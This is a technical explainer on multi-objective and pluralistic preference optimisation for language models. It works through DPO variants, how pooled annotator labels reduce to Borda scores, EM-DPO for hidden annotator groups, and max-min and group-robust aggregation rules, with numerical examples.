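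A constrained method instead maximises one criterion while keeping another at or above a set minimum. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does this with pairwise preferences, maximising a primary criterion with the usual KL penalty and enforcing adjustable lower bounds on the secondary ones. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, the paper reports policies that dominate those from the comparison methods.

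In theory, some weighting of the criteria would produce the same policy as a constraint on a criterion's average score. But the developer doesn't know that weighting in advance, and it changes with the data and the model. With a constraint, the developer sets the required level and training finds the weight.

A constraint on average honesty also allows individual responses to score below the required average. With the original scores, a required average of at least 3 and no KL penalty, the most helpful policy writes the medium summary half the time and the long one the other half. Its average honesty is exactly 3, but half its readers get the long summary, which scores 2. Putting honesty first in every response requires a rule for individual pairs, such as labelling the more honest response the winner and using helpfulness only to break ties. That rule gives a consistent ranking, which DPO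 can train on, but it would favour a slightly more honest response however much less helpful it was.

### When the criteria pull the training in different directions

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often quality and conciseness conflict in pairs of Reddit summaries. Human labellers chose the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The two criteria conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, where the better summary was the longer one.

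For a single conflicting pair, no update can help both criteria, because any change in the gap that lowers one loss raises the other. But a training batch contains many pairs, and some change to the network may improve both criteria across the whole batch. Loss weighting can miss this change and make one criterion worse if the other has most of the weight or a much larger gradient (which determines the direction and size of its contribution to the update).

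Chen and colleagues propose RACO, which starts from the weighted gradient and searches within a fixed distance of it for the direction that most helps whichever criterion gains least. This search can overcorrect and favour the criterion the user cares about less, so RACO caps each criterion's share of the correction at its weight. Chen and colleagues prove that the points where training can settle are also stationary points of the ordinary weighted loss. RACO therefore aims at the same compromise as loss weighting, and any advantage must come from how fast training gets there or which of many possible solutions it finds.

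When quality had 80% of the weight, loss weighting, RACO and a third method, AMoPO, all made Llama-3.1-8B better at telling good summaries from bad ones, but only RACO also improved its preference for concise ones. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of each of the other two methods on four small models, giving eight results per weighting. RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, and 47% to 71% with equal weights, where three results were below 50%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would require a win rate of about 61% to be clearly above chance. Four results reached that level with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, and two did with equal weights. GPT-5.1 also had instructions to put harmlessness first, so it judged responses by the same priority whatever the weighting.

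### Serving many weightings

Different users may want different weightings, and the most direct way to provide them is to train one model for each, as MODPO does. Training compute and the number of models to store both grow with the number of weightings.

Another approach trains one model per criterion and averages their parameters. If θ_help and θ_hon are the parameters of two models trained from the same starting point, the model for a given weighting is

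θ = w_help · θ_help + w_hon · θ_hon

This takes two training runs, no matter how many weightings users request. It assumes that moving the parameters part of the way from one trained model to the other also moves the behaviour part of the way. This isn't guaranteed, because no training step optimises the intermediate models. Zhou and colleagues tried it with two DPO models and got worse trade-offs than with MODPO.

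The third approach gives one model the weighting as part of its input. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put it at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model by reinforcement learning on the matching weighted reward. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model gave a list if told to be entirely helpful, a similar list with advice to check local laws if the weights were equal, and a refusal if told to be entirely harmless.

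Their method, MAESTRO, also chooses which weightings to train on. A fixed random mix can leave the model poorly trained on some weightings, and the best mix differed between pairs of criteria. MAESTRO therefore shifts its sampling during training towards weightings on which the current model earns the least reward. The table compares methods on BeaverTails with LLaMA-2-7B. Coverage measures how much of the range of trade-offs a method reaches, and higher is better.

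| Method | How it provides a weighting | GPU hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 11 runs | One model each | 101.9 | not listed |
| Rewarded Soups | Averages two single-criterion models | 18.5 | 8.79 |
| Bone Soups | Averages two models trained on uneven mixtures | at least 18.8 | 9.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | 20.1 | 6.60 |
| Panacea | Weights inside added network layers | 20.4 | 7.72 |
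| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | 9.0 | 10.59 |

MAESTRO kept its lead when Lee and colleagues regraded the responses with reward models not used in training, while Rewards-in-Context did much worse. On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups covered almost the same area (1.48 and 1.47). The two criteria for the summaries, quality and faithfulness, were nearly independent, so there was little to trade off.

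DPO can also train a model that takes the weights of the criteria as input. MO-ODPO puts the weights in the prompt, samples two responses and labels the one with the higher weighted reward as the winner. When Lee and colleagues reproduced it on LLaMA-2-7B, the model behaved much the same at every weighting. They point out that changing the weights can change the label only if each response is better on one of the two criteria. The original experiments produced a range of trade-offs, but they used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all of its parameters.

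All these methods need someone to state the weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) instead infers them from each prompt, so users don't have to choose them, but two people who ask the same question get the same weights.

### λ-DPO and control after training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, propose a loss for UltraFeedback's format, with several responses and several criteria. Their method, λ-DPO, represents each criterion k as a probability distribution over the responses, p_k, and mixes the distributions using weights λ_k that add up to one:

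p_λ(y_i | x) = Σ λ_k · p_k(y_i | x), summing over the criteria

The loss adds up the best-of-set losses for the individual responses, each weighted by its share of the mixture:

L = −Σ p_λ(y_i | x) · log [exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j)], with r_i as the implicit rewards and both sums over the responses

Suppose the helpfulness distribution gives the long summary 70%, the medium one 25% and the short one 5%, and the honesty distribution gives the reverse. With equal weights, the mixture is 37.5% long, 25% medium and 37.5% short. The medium summary, which had the best average score in the first table, now has the lowest share. Mixing distributions works like pooling votes, so a response that comes first on one criterion and last on another can beat one that comes second on both.

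Sun and colleagues say that users can change λ after training to get a different trade-off from the same model. The equations don't support this. During training, λ varies at random and changes the target p_λ, but the policy receives only the prompt x. It has to give the same answer whatever λ is, so the best it can do is fit the average target. The loss is linear in λ, which makes this exact:

E[L(λ)] = L(E[λ])

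When the weights λ are drawn uniformly at random over four criteria, each weight averages 0.25. Training on random weights therefore has the same expected loss as training on the fixed equal mixture, and the trained model has no input for a user to specify a different λ. Adding the weights to the prompt would fix this, because the policy would become π(y | x, λ) and each weighting could have its own target.

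The experiments report accuracy on six benchmarks, including MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). λ-DPO's average was higher than DPO's on all four models, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. These benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, so the experiments don't test control either, such as whether a response becomes more helpful when helpfulness gets more weight.

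On the smallest Llama model, most of the gain seems to have come from using whole lists instead of pairs, rather than from combining criteria. DPO averaged 43.7%, λ-DPO runs that each used a single criterion averaged between 45.5% and 45.8%, and the equal mixture averaged 46.2%. More than two-thirds of the improvement thus appeared with one criterion. Putting all the weight on honesty also gave almost the same TruthfulQA score as putting it all on helpfulness (27.9% and 28.0%).

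Sun and colleagues also tried a learned schedule that samples some values of λ more often than others, which raised the average to 46.8%. Since the policy still doesn't receive λ, the schedule amounts to another fixed mixture. For the ten weightings they list, that mixture is roughly 20%, 23%, 32% and 25%. They chose the sampling probabilities by fitting a formula with 15 coefficients to five earlier results on the same benchmarks, so the extra 0.6 points may partly come from tuning to those benchmarks. To test control, they would need to give one trained model the same prompts under several weightings and score each criterion separately, as Lee and colleagues did with eleven weightings.

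## What DPO learns when annotators disagree

Rankings of the same summaries can differ as much between people as between criteria. Datasets like UltraFeedback record which criterion each score belongs to, but most preference datasets don't record who gave each label. DPO therefore pools the labels of people who want different things and fits one set of implicit rewards to all of them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they had in mind. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students,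 so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

### From mixed readers to Borda scores

Suppose every reader follows a Bradley–Terry model, but their scores differ. Half the readers score all three summaries 0, so they choose at random. The other half score the medium summary 6, the short one 3 and the long one 0. In the pooled labels, medium beats short 73% of the time and short beats long 73% of the time. In a single Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that medium beats long are the sum of the log-odds for those two comparisons, so a model that fits both figures predicts that medium beats long 88% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because half the readers choose at random however bad the long summary is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues,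 2025) uses a similar example with two types of reader to prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

DPO still settles on some set of implicit rewards when none fits. To see which, fix a prompt and suppose that both responses in each pair come from the same pool of candidates. Let r(y) be the implicit reward of response y. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one implicit reward brings no improvement, and this requires

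E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[P(y ≻ z)]

Both averages are over alternatives z drawn from the comparison data. The right side is the Borda score of y, the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the left side is the share that the fitted model predicts it wins. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher implicit reward.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to Zermelo's early work on paired comparisons and to Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues applied it to DPO. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each response independently, whereas a real network's scores depend on shared parameters.

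Implicit rewards are relative to the reference policy, so the response with the highest Borda score gets the largest proportional increase in probability, but the trained policy may still generate another response more often.

### Three types of reader

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with an example about summaries. Three types of reader are equally common, and each follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. The Borda scores below are for data in which all three summaries appear equally often, and a comparison between a summary and itself counts as half a win.

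| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

When annotators compare the medium summary with the long one, type A picks the medium one 5% of the time and types B and C each pick it 73% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. Annotators also pick the medium summary over the short one 50.3% of the time on average, and they choose equally often between the short and long ones. DPO therefore ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward.

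The cause is the shape of the logistic function. Type A prefers long to medium by 3 points, while types B and C each prefer medium to long by 1 point. A 3-point difference puts the probability that a reader chooses the preferred summary 45 percentage points above 50%, and a 1-point difference puts it 23 percentage points above. Types B and C together therefore shift choices towards the medium summary by 46 percentage points, slightly more than the 45 by which type A shifts them towards the long one.

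The medium summary's 50.3% majority is very narrow. A developer would need roughly 95,000 labels on a single pair to distinguish it reliably from an even split, and the medium summary would lose both contests if type C valued it at 0.95 instead of 1. With the value at 1, its implicit reward would be only 0.013 higher than the others', even with unlimited data. With β = 0.5 and the toy reference policy, DPO would raise its probability from 30% to 30.5%, while the policy that maximises average reward under the same KL penalty would cut it to 18%. DPO's practical failure here is that it barely changes the policy, when a strong preference for the other two summaries should have changed it.

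The margin can be wider. If type C valued the medium summary at 1.9, that summary would win 55% of its contests, although its average reward would still be slightly lower than the others' (1.30 against 1.33). Shirali and colleagues also describe a population in which everyone values one response at 0.5. In that population, 90% of people slightly prefer a second response, valuing it at 1, and the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The second response wins 56% of the time, although its average reward is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first.

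In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) derive a more general version of this effect. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model then averages people's feature weights, but counts each person in proportion to the variance of their choices. People with the firmest preferences count least because their choices vary least.

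Majority voting can make a narrow margin decisive. If a very large panel judged each pair and the developer kept only the majority label, the medium summary would win 100% of its contests instead of 50.3%, and DPO's loss would increase its lead without limit. As Halpern and colleagues point out, training on majority labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. With only a few votes per pair, the majority label for a contest this close would be almost random.

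The summaries example is unusual because a single Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0, 0.013 and 0 reproduces all three percentages exactly. DPO therefore fits the labels perfectly, yet its ranking still differs from the ranking by average reward. So accurate predictions of new labels are no evidence that a model has learned average reward.

### Why the sampled alternatives matter

When one Bradley–Terry model fits every pair, unlimited data lead to the same scores whichever pairs the developer collects. Otherwise, training trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of reader and three responses, here called X, Y and Z.

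| Response | Type A | Type B | Average reward | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57% |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 52% |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | – |

Y beats X with 50.2% of the votes. If Z is rare in the data, this comparison decides the order and Y comes first. As Z becomes more common, X's better record against it matters more. When X and Y are equally common, raising Z's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% puts X first, even though Y still has the higher average reward. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the Borda scores themselves have changed.

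The candidates usually come from a language model, so the mix of candidates depends on what that model tends to generate. If it often rewords the same answer, other responses are compared with those near-copies more often. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-copies can change the rewards that standard training assigns. They propose giving a response less weight when many others are similar to it, which limits the effect of near-copies. However, the developer must choose how to measure similarity between texts, and the learned rewards still depend on average win rates, now with different weights.

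Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They treated groups with different political leanings as types of reader and estimated each group's rewards from how often it chose each answer. In 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appears as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could alter the top answer. For half of the rankings that could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

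In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, but "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability changed which answer had the highest Borda score.

These figures show what could happen under an unfavourable choice of alternatives. The search for such a choice could make some answers almost absent from the sample. Borda scores and average rewards gave the same ranking for most questions, perhaps because the political groups often answered alike. Respondents each picked the option that described them and never compared answers in pairs, so the analysis doesn't show how often the problem affects preferences between chatbot responses.

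### What anonymous labels allow

Better training on the same labels can't guarantee a ranking by average reward. In a second, hypothetical population, everyone values the medium summary at 0.013 and the other two at 0. Anonymous labels from this population would show the same percentages on every pair as those from types A, B and C. But the medium summary has the highest average reward in this population and the lowest in the first. Any method that uses only the labels must give the same ranking for both populations, so it must be wrong for one. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds for any continuous model of choice when there are at least two responses and two types of reader.

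A developer can learn more from the labels by making assumptions about the disagreement. Aouad and colleagues assume that it is symmetric, so that deviations above and below the average reward are equally likely. The majority in each pair then favours the response with the higher average reward. Their method replaces a loss like DPO's with one that counts only whether the predicted order matches each label. They tested it on 200 simulated people, using choices that GPT-4o-mini generated from survey answers. Standard reward learning ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average reward, and the new method 8%, although the simulated preferences weren't symmetric. The method would still put the medium summary first in the example above, because a few readers value the short or long summary far more than the rest do.

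Siththaranjan and colleagues use anonymous labels more modestly, to detect hidden context. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a distribution of possible scores. The loss is the negative log of the probability that a score drawn from the winner's distribution exceeds one drawn from the loser's. A response gets a wide distribution if one score cannot easily explain its results against other responses.

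They tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where annotators judged some pairs by one criterion and the rest by the other. Pooling the two sets hides which criterion applied to each pair. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot produce harmful text. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one, and how often it identified the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

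| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, lowest 1% | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the results of judging each response by a score near the bottom of its distribution. This halves the failures on jailbreak prompts compared with the standard model, but lowers accuracy by two points. The distributions also showed that the pooled data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. In a version that used normal distributions, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data.

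The experiment tested reward models without training a chatbot on them. The method also doesn't distinguish readers who disagree with each other from readers who waver, and it draws the scores of two responses independently even though the same person judged both. Scoring responses by the low end of the distribution penalises any response that divides readers. With types A, B and C, it would favour the medium summary, which everyone values at 1, over summaries that most readers value at 0. This caution makes sense when readers disagree about harm, but less when they disagree about length.

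### Using information about annotators

Linking two labels from the same person provides some of the missing information, as repeated answers do for a single pair. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO, which in effect assumes that the average reader's chance of choosing a response is the logistic function of the average difference in reward. They add the next useful term of a Taylor expansion:

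P(medium ≻ short) ≈ σ(g) + (α/2) · σ″(g) · V

Here g is the gap in implicit reward, V is the variance between readers in how much more they value the medium summary, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the theory, the strength of the correction, α, is 1. To estimate V, the developer trains another model to predict the chance that one person would make both of two given choices. The two choices can come from different prompts, so annotators don't have to answer the same question twice.

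The correction worked in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user. DPO favoured a compromise between the types, whereas the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward and came closer to the best policy as α increased.

At the theoretical strength, though, the correction doesn't fix the summaries example. Even with exact estimates of the choice probabilities, training from the reference policy would increase the medium summary's lead from 0.013 to 0.022. The added term is zero when the gap is zero, and near that point it mainly enlarges the lead the votes already give. Only an α above about 2.4 would reverse the order. The correction is an approximation built around small differences between readers, so it can fail when those differences are large.

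If every type of reader labels every pair, an exact solution exists. Shirali and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all n types agree, and use the loss

L = −log σ(n · g)

In the summaries example, the three types unanimously pick short over medium 6.9% of the time and medium over short 2.5% of the time. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous comparisons, so its log-odds are 1. Dividing by the number of types gives 0.33, exactly the difference in average reward. This works because the odds of a unanimous choice are the product of the types' Bradley–Terry odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their differences in reward.

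The drawback is that the method leaves unused 91% of the medium–short comparisons and 98% of the short–long comparisons, where types A and B strongly disagree. It also depends on readers sometimes choosing against their own preference, because it infers how much type B dislikes the medium summary from how rarely type B picks it. If readers always chose the summary they preferred, they would never all agree on medium versus short, and there would be nothing to train on.

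Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods when there are more than three equally common annotator types. If a loss depends on a pair only through the trained and reference policies and is guaranteed to find the best policy, it must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the labels, but the developer must know each annotator's type, and must train and store several reward models.

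To test the unanimous-label loss on a language model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts and responses from Anthropic's data. They replaced the human labels with labels from three simulated types of annotator, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. They then measured how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as the average reward.

| Training method | One label from a random type | Unanimous labels |
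|---|---|---|
| DPO or its corrected loss | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Separate reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

The unanimous labels improved DPO in all five runs, by between 1.0 and 8.7 points, but the comparison doesn't count most of the labelling they required. For each pair, the researchers drew new labels from all three annotator types until they agreed, so no pair was lost and both methods trained on the same number of pairs. In the summaries example, this procedure would need about 32 labels for each medium–short comparison, against one for ordinary DPO. Real annotators might also remember their earlier answers and repeat them. The two methods have not been compared using the same total number of labels. Switching from DPO to a separate reward model made a much larger difference, about 22 points, without any information about the annotators.

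### Is average reward the right target?

All these repairs treat average reward as the goal. Shirali and colleagues defend this goal with a proof. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so preference data cannot determine a constant added to all of one type's rewards. They argue that a rule for combining rewards is well defined only if such constants don't affect the final ranking. Under mild conditions, the only rules that qualify are affine, which are weighted sums of the types' rewards plus a constant.

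The proof excludes a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off type. With the original numbers, that rule picks the medium summary, which gives every type a reward of 1. Adding 10 to all the rewards of types A and C changes nobody's choices, but type B is then always the worst off, so the rule picks the short summary. The short and long summaries still have equal average rewards, higher than the medium summary's.

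The argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. It considers adding a constant to each type's rewards, but not rescaling them. Rewards in a Bradley–Terry model reflect both how much people care and how consistently they choose. If type A became more careful and its estimated rewards doubled to 0, 2 and 8, the long summary would have the highest average by far, although type A's wishes hadn't changed. If a well-defined rule also had to give the same result after such rescaling, average reward would fail too.

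The proof also doesn't rule out Borda scores. It covers only rules that combine the rewards of one response at a time, and a response's Borda score depends on the alternatives as well. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda score satisfies their consistency condition, but object that its ranking depends on how the alternatives are sampled.

Aouad and colleagues instead appeal to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk. But the utilities in that theorem describe people's preferences between gambles. The rewards in preference learning come from how often people choose one text over another, and need not match those utilities. Neither argument requires equal weights. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weighting as the natural default, but accept that policymakers might want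 to give disadvantaged people more weight.

A developer may also care about how evenly a policy serves people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's rewards ranks the equal one higher. They report that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator can provide enough information about the population to optimise such rules. The assumptions have to set a common scale and zero point for people's rewards, because choices alone don't determine them.

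By this standard, the medium summary is a reasonable choice. The short summary has a higher average reward because type B readers value it highly, but two thirds of readers value it at 0. Shirali and colleagues describe DPO's selection of the medium summary as promoting mediocrity. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see a case for giving extreme preferences less weight, since catering to a small group with very strong preferences could be dangerous. But in the Pell Grant example, the same tendency hurts the students who most need the information.

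Using DPO determines whether annotator disagreement is preserved or averaged out, even if the developer never states a choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists this among the decisions that every RLHF pipeline involves, and finds that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all.

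## Modelling groups of people with different preferences

DPO fits one ranking to everyone's labels, and anonymous labels don't contain enough information to recover the separate rankings. A developer who records where each label came from can keep several rankings and link each to the people who hold it. With *known groups*, every label has a tag, such as the annotator's country. With *hidden groups*, the developer can see which labels came from the same person but has to infer which people are alike. With *individual users*, the model adapts to each person separately.

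Serving different groups is easy when the groups are known and users say which one they belong to. The developer can train one policy per group with ordinary DPO, or put the group's name in the prompt, much as a prompt can include criterion weights. Serving them is harder when nobody has recorded the groups, or when all the groups have to share one policy.

### Finding hidden groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, adapt DPO to hidden groups. Their method, EM-DPO, uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way to sort data that comes from several unlabelled sources. The developer chooses a number of types and keeps one policy for each. Training then repeats two steps:

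1. Estimate each annotator's type. The chance that annotator i belongs to type k is γ_ik = η_k · P_k(i) / Σ_j η_j · P_j(i). Here η_k is the estimated share of type k in the population, and P_k(i) is the probability that policy k's implicit rewards give to all of annotator i's choices together.
2. Retrain the policies. The new η_k is the average of γ_ik over all annotators. Policy k trains with DPO on everyone's choices, and annotator i's choices have weight γ_ik.

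Suppose there are two types, each with an estimated share of one half. Policy 1 currently predicts that a reader will pick a long summary over a short one 70% of the time, and policy 2 predicts 30%. Three annotators have each compared a long and a short summary of each of three articles.

| Annotator | Choices | Chance of type 1, first round | Chance of type 1, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | long, long, long | 0.93 | 0.99 |
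| Ben | long, long, short | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Cara | short, short, short | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Ben's choices have a probability of 0.7 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.147 under policy 1 and 0.3 · 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.063 under policy 2, so his chance of being type 1 is 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063) = 0.70. If each policy then fits its weighted labels exactly, policy 1's prediction rises to 82% and policy 2's falls to 21%, which moves the second round of estimates closer to 0 or 1.

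Two policies that start out identical would stay identical, because every annotator would fit both equally well and both would get the same training. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough clustering of the annotators, and they warn that the result can depend on this starting point. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, and computation grows at least as fast.

### What pairs can't show about the mix

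Annotators can be sorted into types only if their choices carry information about type. Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights that differ between people. Let length be the only feature, with a value of −1 for the short summary, 0 for the medium one and 1 for the long one. Half the readers give length a weight of w and the other half a weight of −w.

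| Population | Any pair | Best of three: short / medium / long |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent (w = 0) | 50 / 50 | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| Two mild camps (w = 1) | 50 / 50 | 38% / 24% / 38% |
| Two firm camps (w = 2) | 50 / 50 | 44% / 12% / 44% |

Every pair splits evenly whatever w is. Chidambaram and colleagues use opposite camps like these to prove that one binary choice per annotator can't identify the mix of preferences, even with infinitely many annotators. One choice from three options can, because members of both camps rarely pick the medium summary. The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics, which requires that:

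- each person chooses among at least three responses by the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, with rewards that are linear in known features;
- the distribution of weights across people doesn't have very heavy tails (a normal distribution qualifies, a log-normal one doesn't);
- the features vary continuously in every direction around zero;
- a person's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

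These conditions are hard to meet with text. Nobody knows the relevant features in advance, and people who write their own prompts break the last condition, because what they ask about depends on who they are. The assumption about how people choose also matters a lot. Without it, no fixed number of options is always enough, as Ouaguenouni and colleagues proved.

Linking several pairwise comparisons from the same person is an alternative to three-way choices. In the mild camps above, someone who compares a long and a short summary for each of two articles will favour the same length both times in 79% of cases, against 50% for an indifferent reader. Two linked pairs per person would therefore distinguish the populations in this example. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that many varied pairs from one person can identify that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number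 of features. Their formula also uses the person's probability of choosing each response, which can't be determined from a single answer.

One experiment tested three-way choices on simulated annotators, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice among short self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the trained policies ordered new pairs correctly.

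| Training | Personality 1 (30% of people) | Its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO policies, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposite personalities but slightly lowered it for the third. Average accuracy, weighted by group size, was about 60% with three-way choices and 58% for both EM-DPO on pairs and ordinary DPO. Most of the gap to the policies for known personalities remained, though those policies also had more data.

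In the survey experiment, each simulated person from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan gave 32 answers. EM-DPO widened the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers in all four countries but hardly changed accuracy. Average accuracy, weighted by population share, was 74.2%, against 73.9% for a single DPO policy. These tests score each group only on the policy that suits it best, so they don't measure how well the method would choose a policy for a new user. The number of types is also a guess. Validation data favoured four types in both experiments, although the first had only three personalities.

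### One policy for every group

If a developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to, or wants everyone to have the same model, they have to combine the groups' preferences. One option is to use average reward. Three others protect the group that does worst, but they measure "worst" differently.

Suppose group A likes detail and values the short summary at 0 and the long one at 1. Group B is in a hurry and values the short summary at 9 and the long one at 5. The policy can randomise between the two summaries, the reference policy writes each with probability 1/2, and the prompt doesn't identify the group. We leave out the KL penalty for now.

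*Max-min reward* maximises the reward of the group whose reward is lowest. Group A has the lower reward with either summary, so the policy always writes the long one, which gives Group A a higher reward than the short one.

*Min-max regret* minimises the largest loss any group suffers from not having its own ideal policy. Group A would lose 1 point if the policy always wrote the short summary, and group B would lose 4 if it always wrote the long one. If the policy writes the long summary 20% of the time, each group loses 0.8 points, and no other mix has a smaller maximum loss.

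*Group-robust DPO* minimises the highest DPO loss of any group. When the implicit reward gap is zero, both groups' losses are 0.69. Any gap in favour of the long summary raises group B's loss, and any gap in favour of the short one raises group A's, so the policy stays where it started, however strongly either group feels.

The table gives the share of long summaries under each rule, first with these rewards and then after two changes to group A's rewards.

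| Rule | Original rewards | Group A's rewards plus 10 | Group A's rewards times 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Max-min reward | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Min-max regret | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Group-robust DPO | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding 10 to all of group A's rewards reverses the max-min decision, although no comparison could reveal the change. Shirali and colleagues point out this weakness in their defence of average reward. Using max-min therefore requires some outside reason to treat a reward of zero as the same level of welfare for both groups. Regret is the gap between a group's reward and that same group's best reward, so the added constant cancels.

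Regret, like average reward, changes when a group's rewards are rescaled. If group A's members only became more consistent, choosing the long summary 99.8% of the time instead of 73%, their estimated rewards would grow about sixfold, and three of the four rules would change the mix. Group-robust DPO is unaffected in this example, but in general its loss depends on how predictable a group's choices are. A group whose members often contradict each other has a high loss even under its ideal policy, so training can focus on that group without benefiting it.

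Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put max-min reward into practice. They learn one reward model per hidden group, using a version of EM that assigns each annotator entirely to the most likely group. During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the policy to increase that group's reward.

A first experiment, with annotators simulated by GPT-4, showed why a single reward model is risky. When two groups of annotators were the same size, the model correctly predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

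The max-min policy beat the starting model in 60.0% of comparisons judged by one group's tastes and 57.5% judged by the other's. With a single reward model trained on equal amounts of data from both groups, the win rates were 52.0% and 56.0%. With a ten-to-one mix, they were 45.1% and 55.1%. The max-min policy also did better for the second group in two other pairs of groups, but each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

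*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces group-robust DPO for known groups. After each example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the example's loss, so groups with a history of high losses have more influence on later updates. The main version includes the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. The weights then determine how much training each group gets, rather than which group's preference the policy follows.

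The researchers tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the IPO loss instead of DPO's. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. They say the method offers little when groups are about equally large and equally hard to learn.

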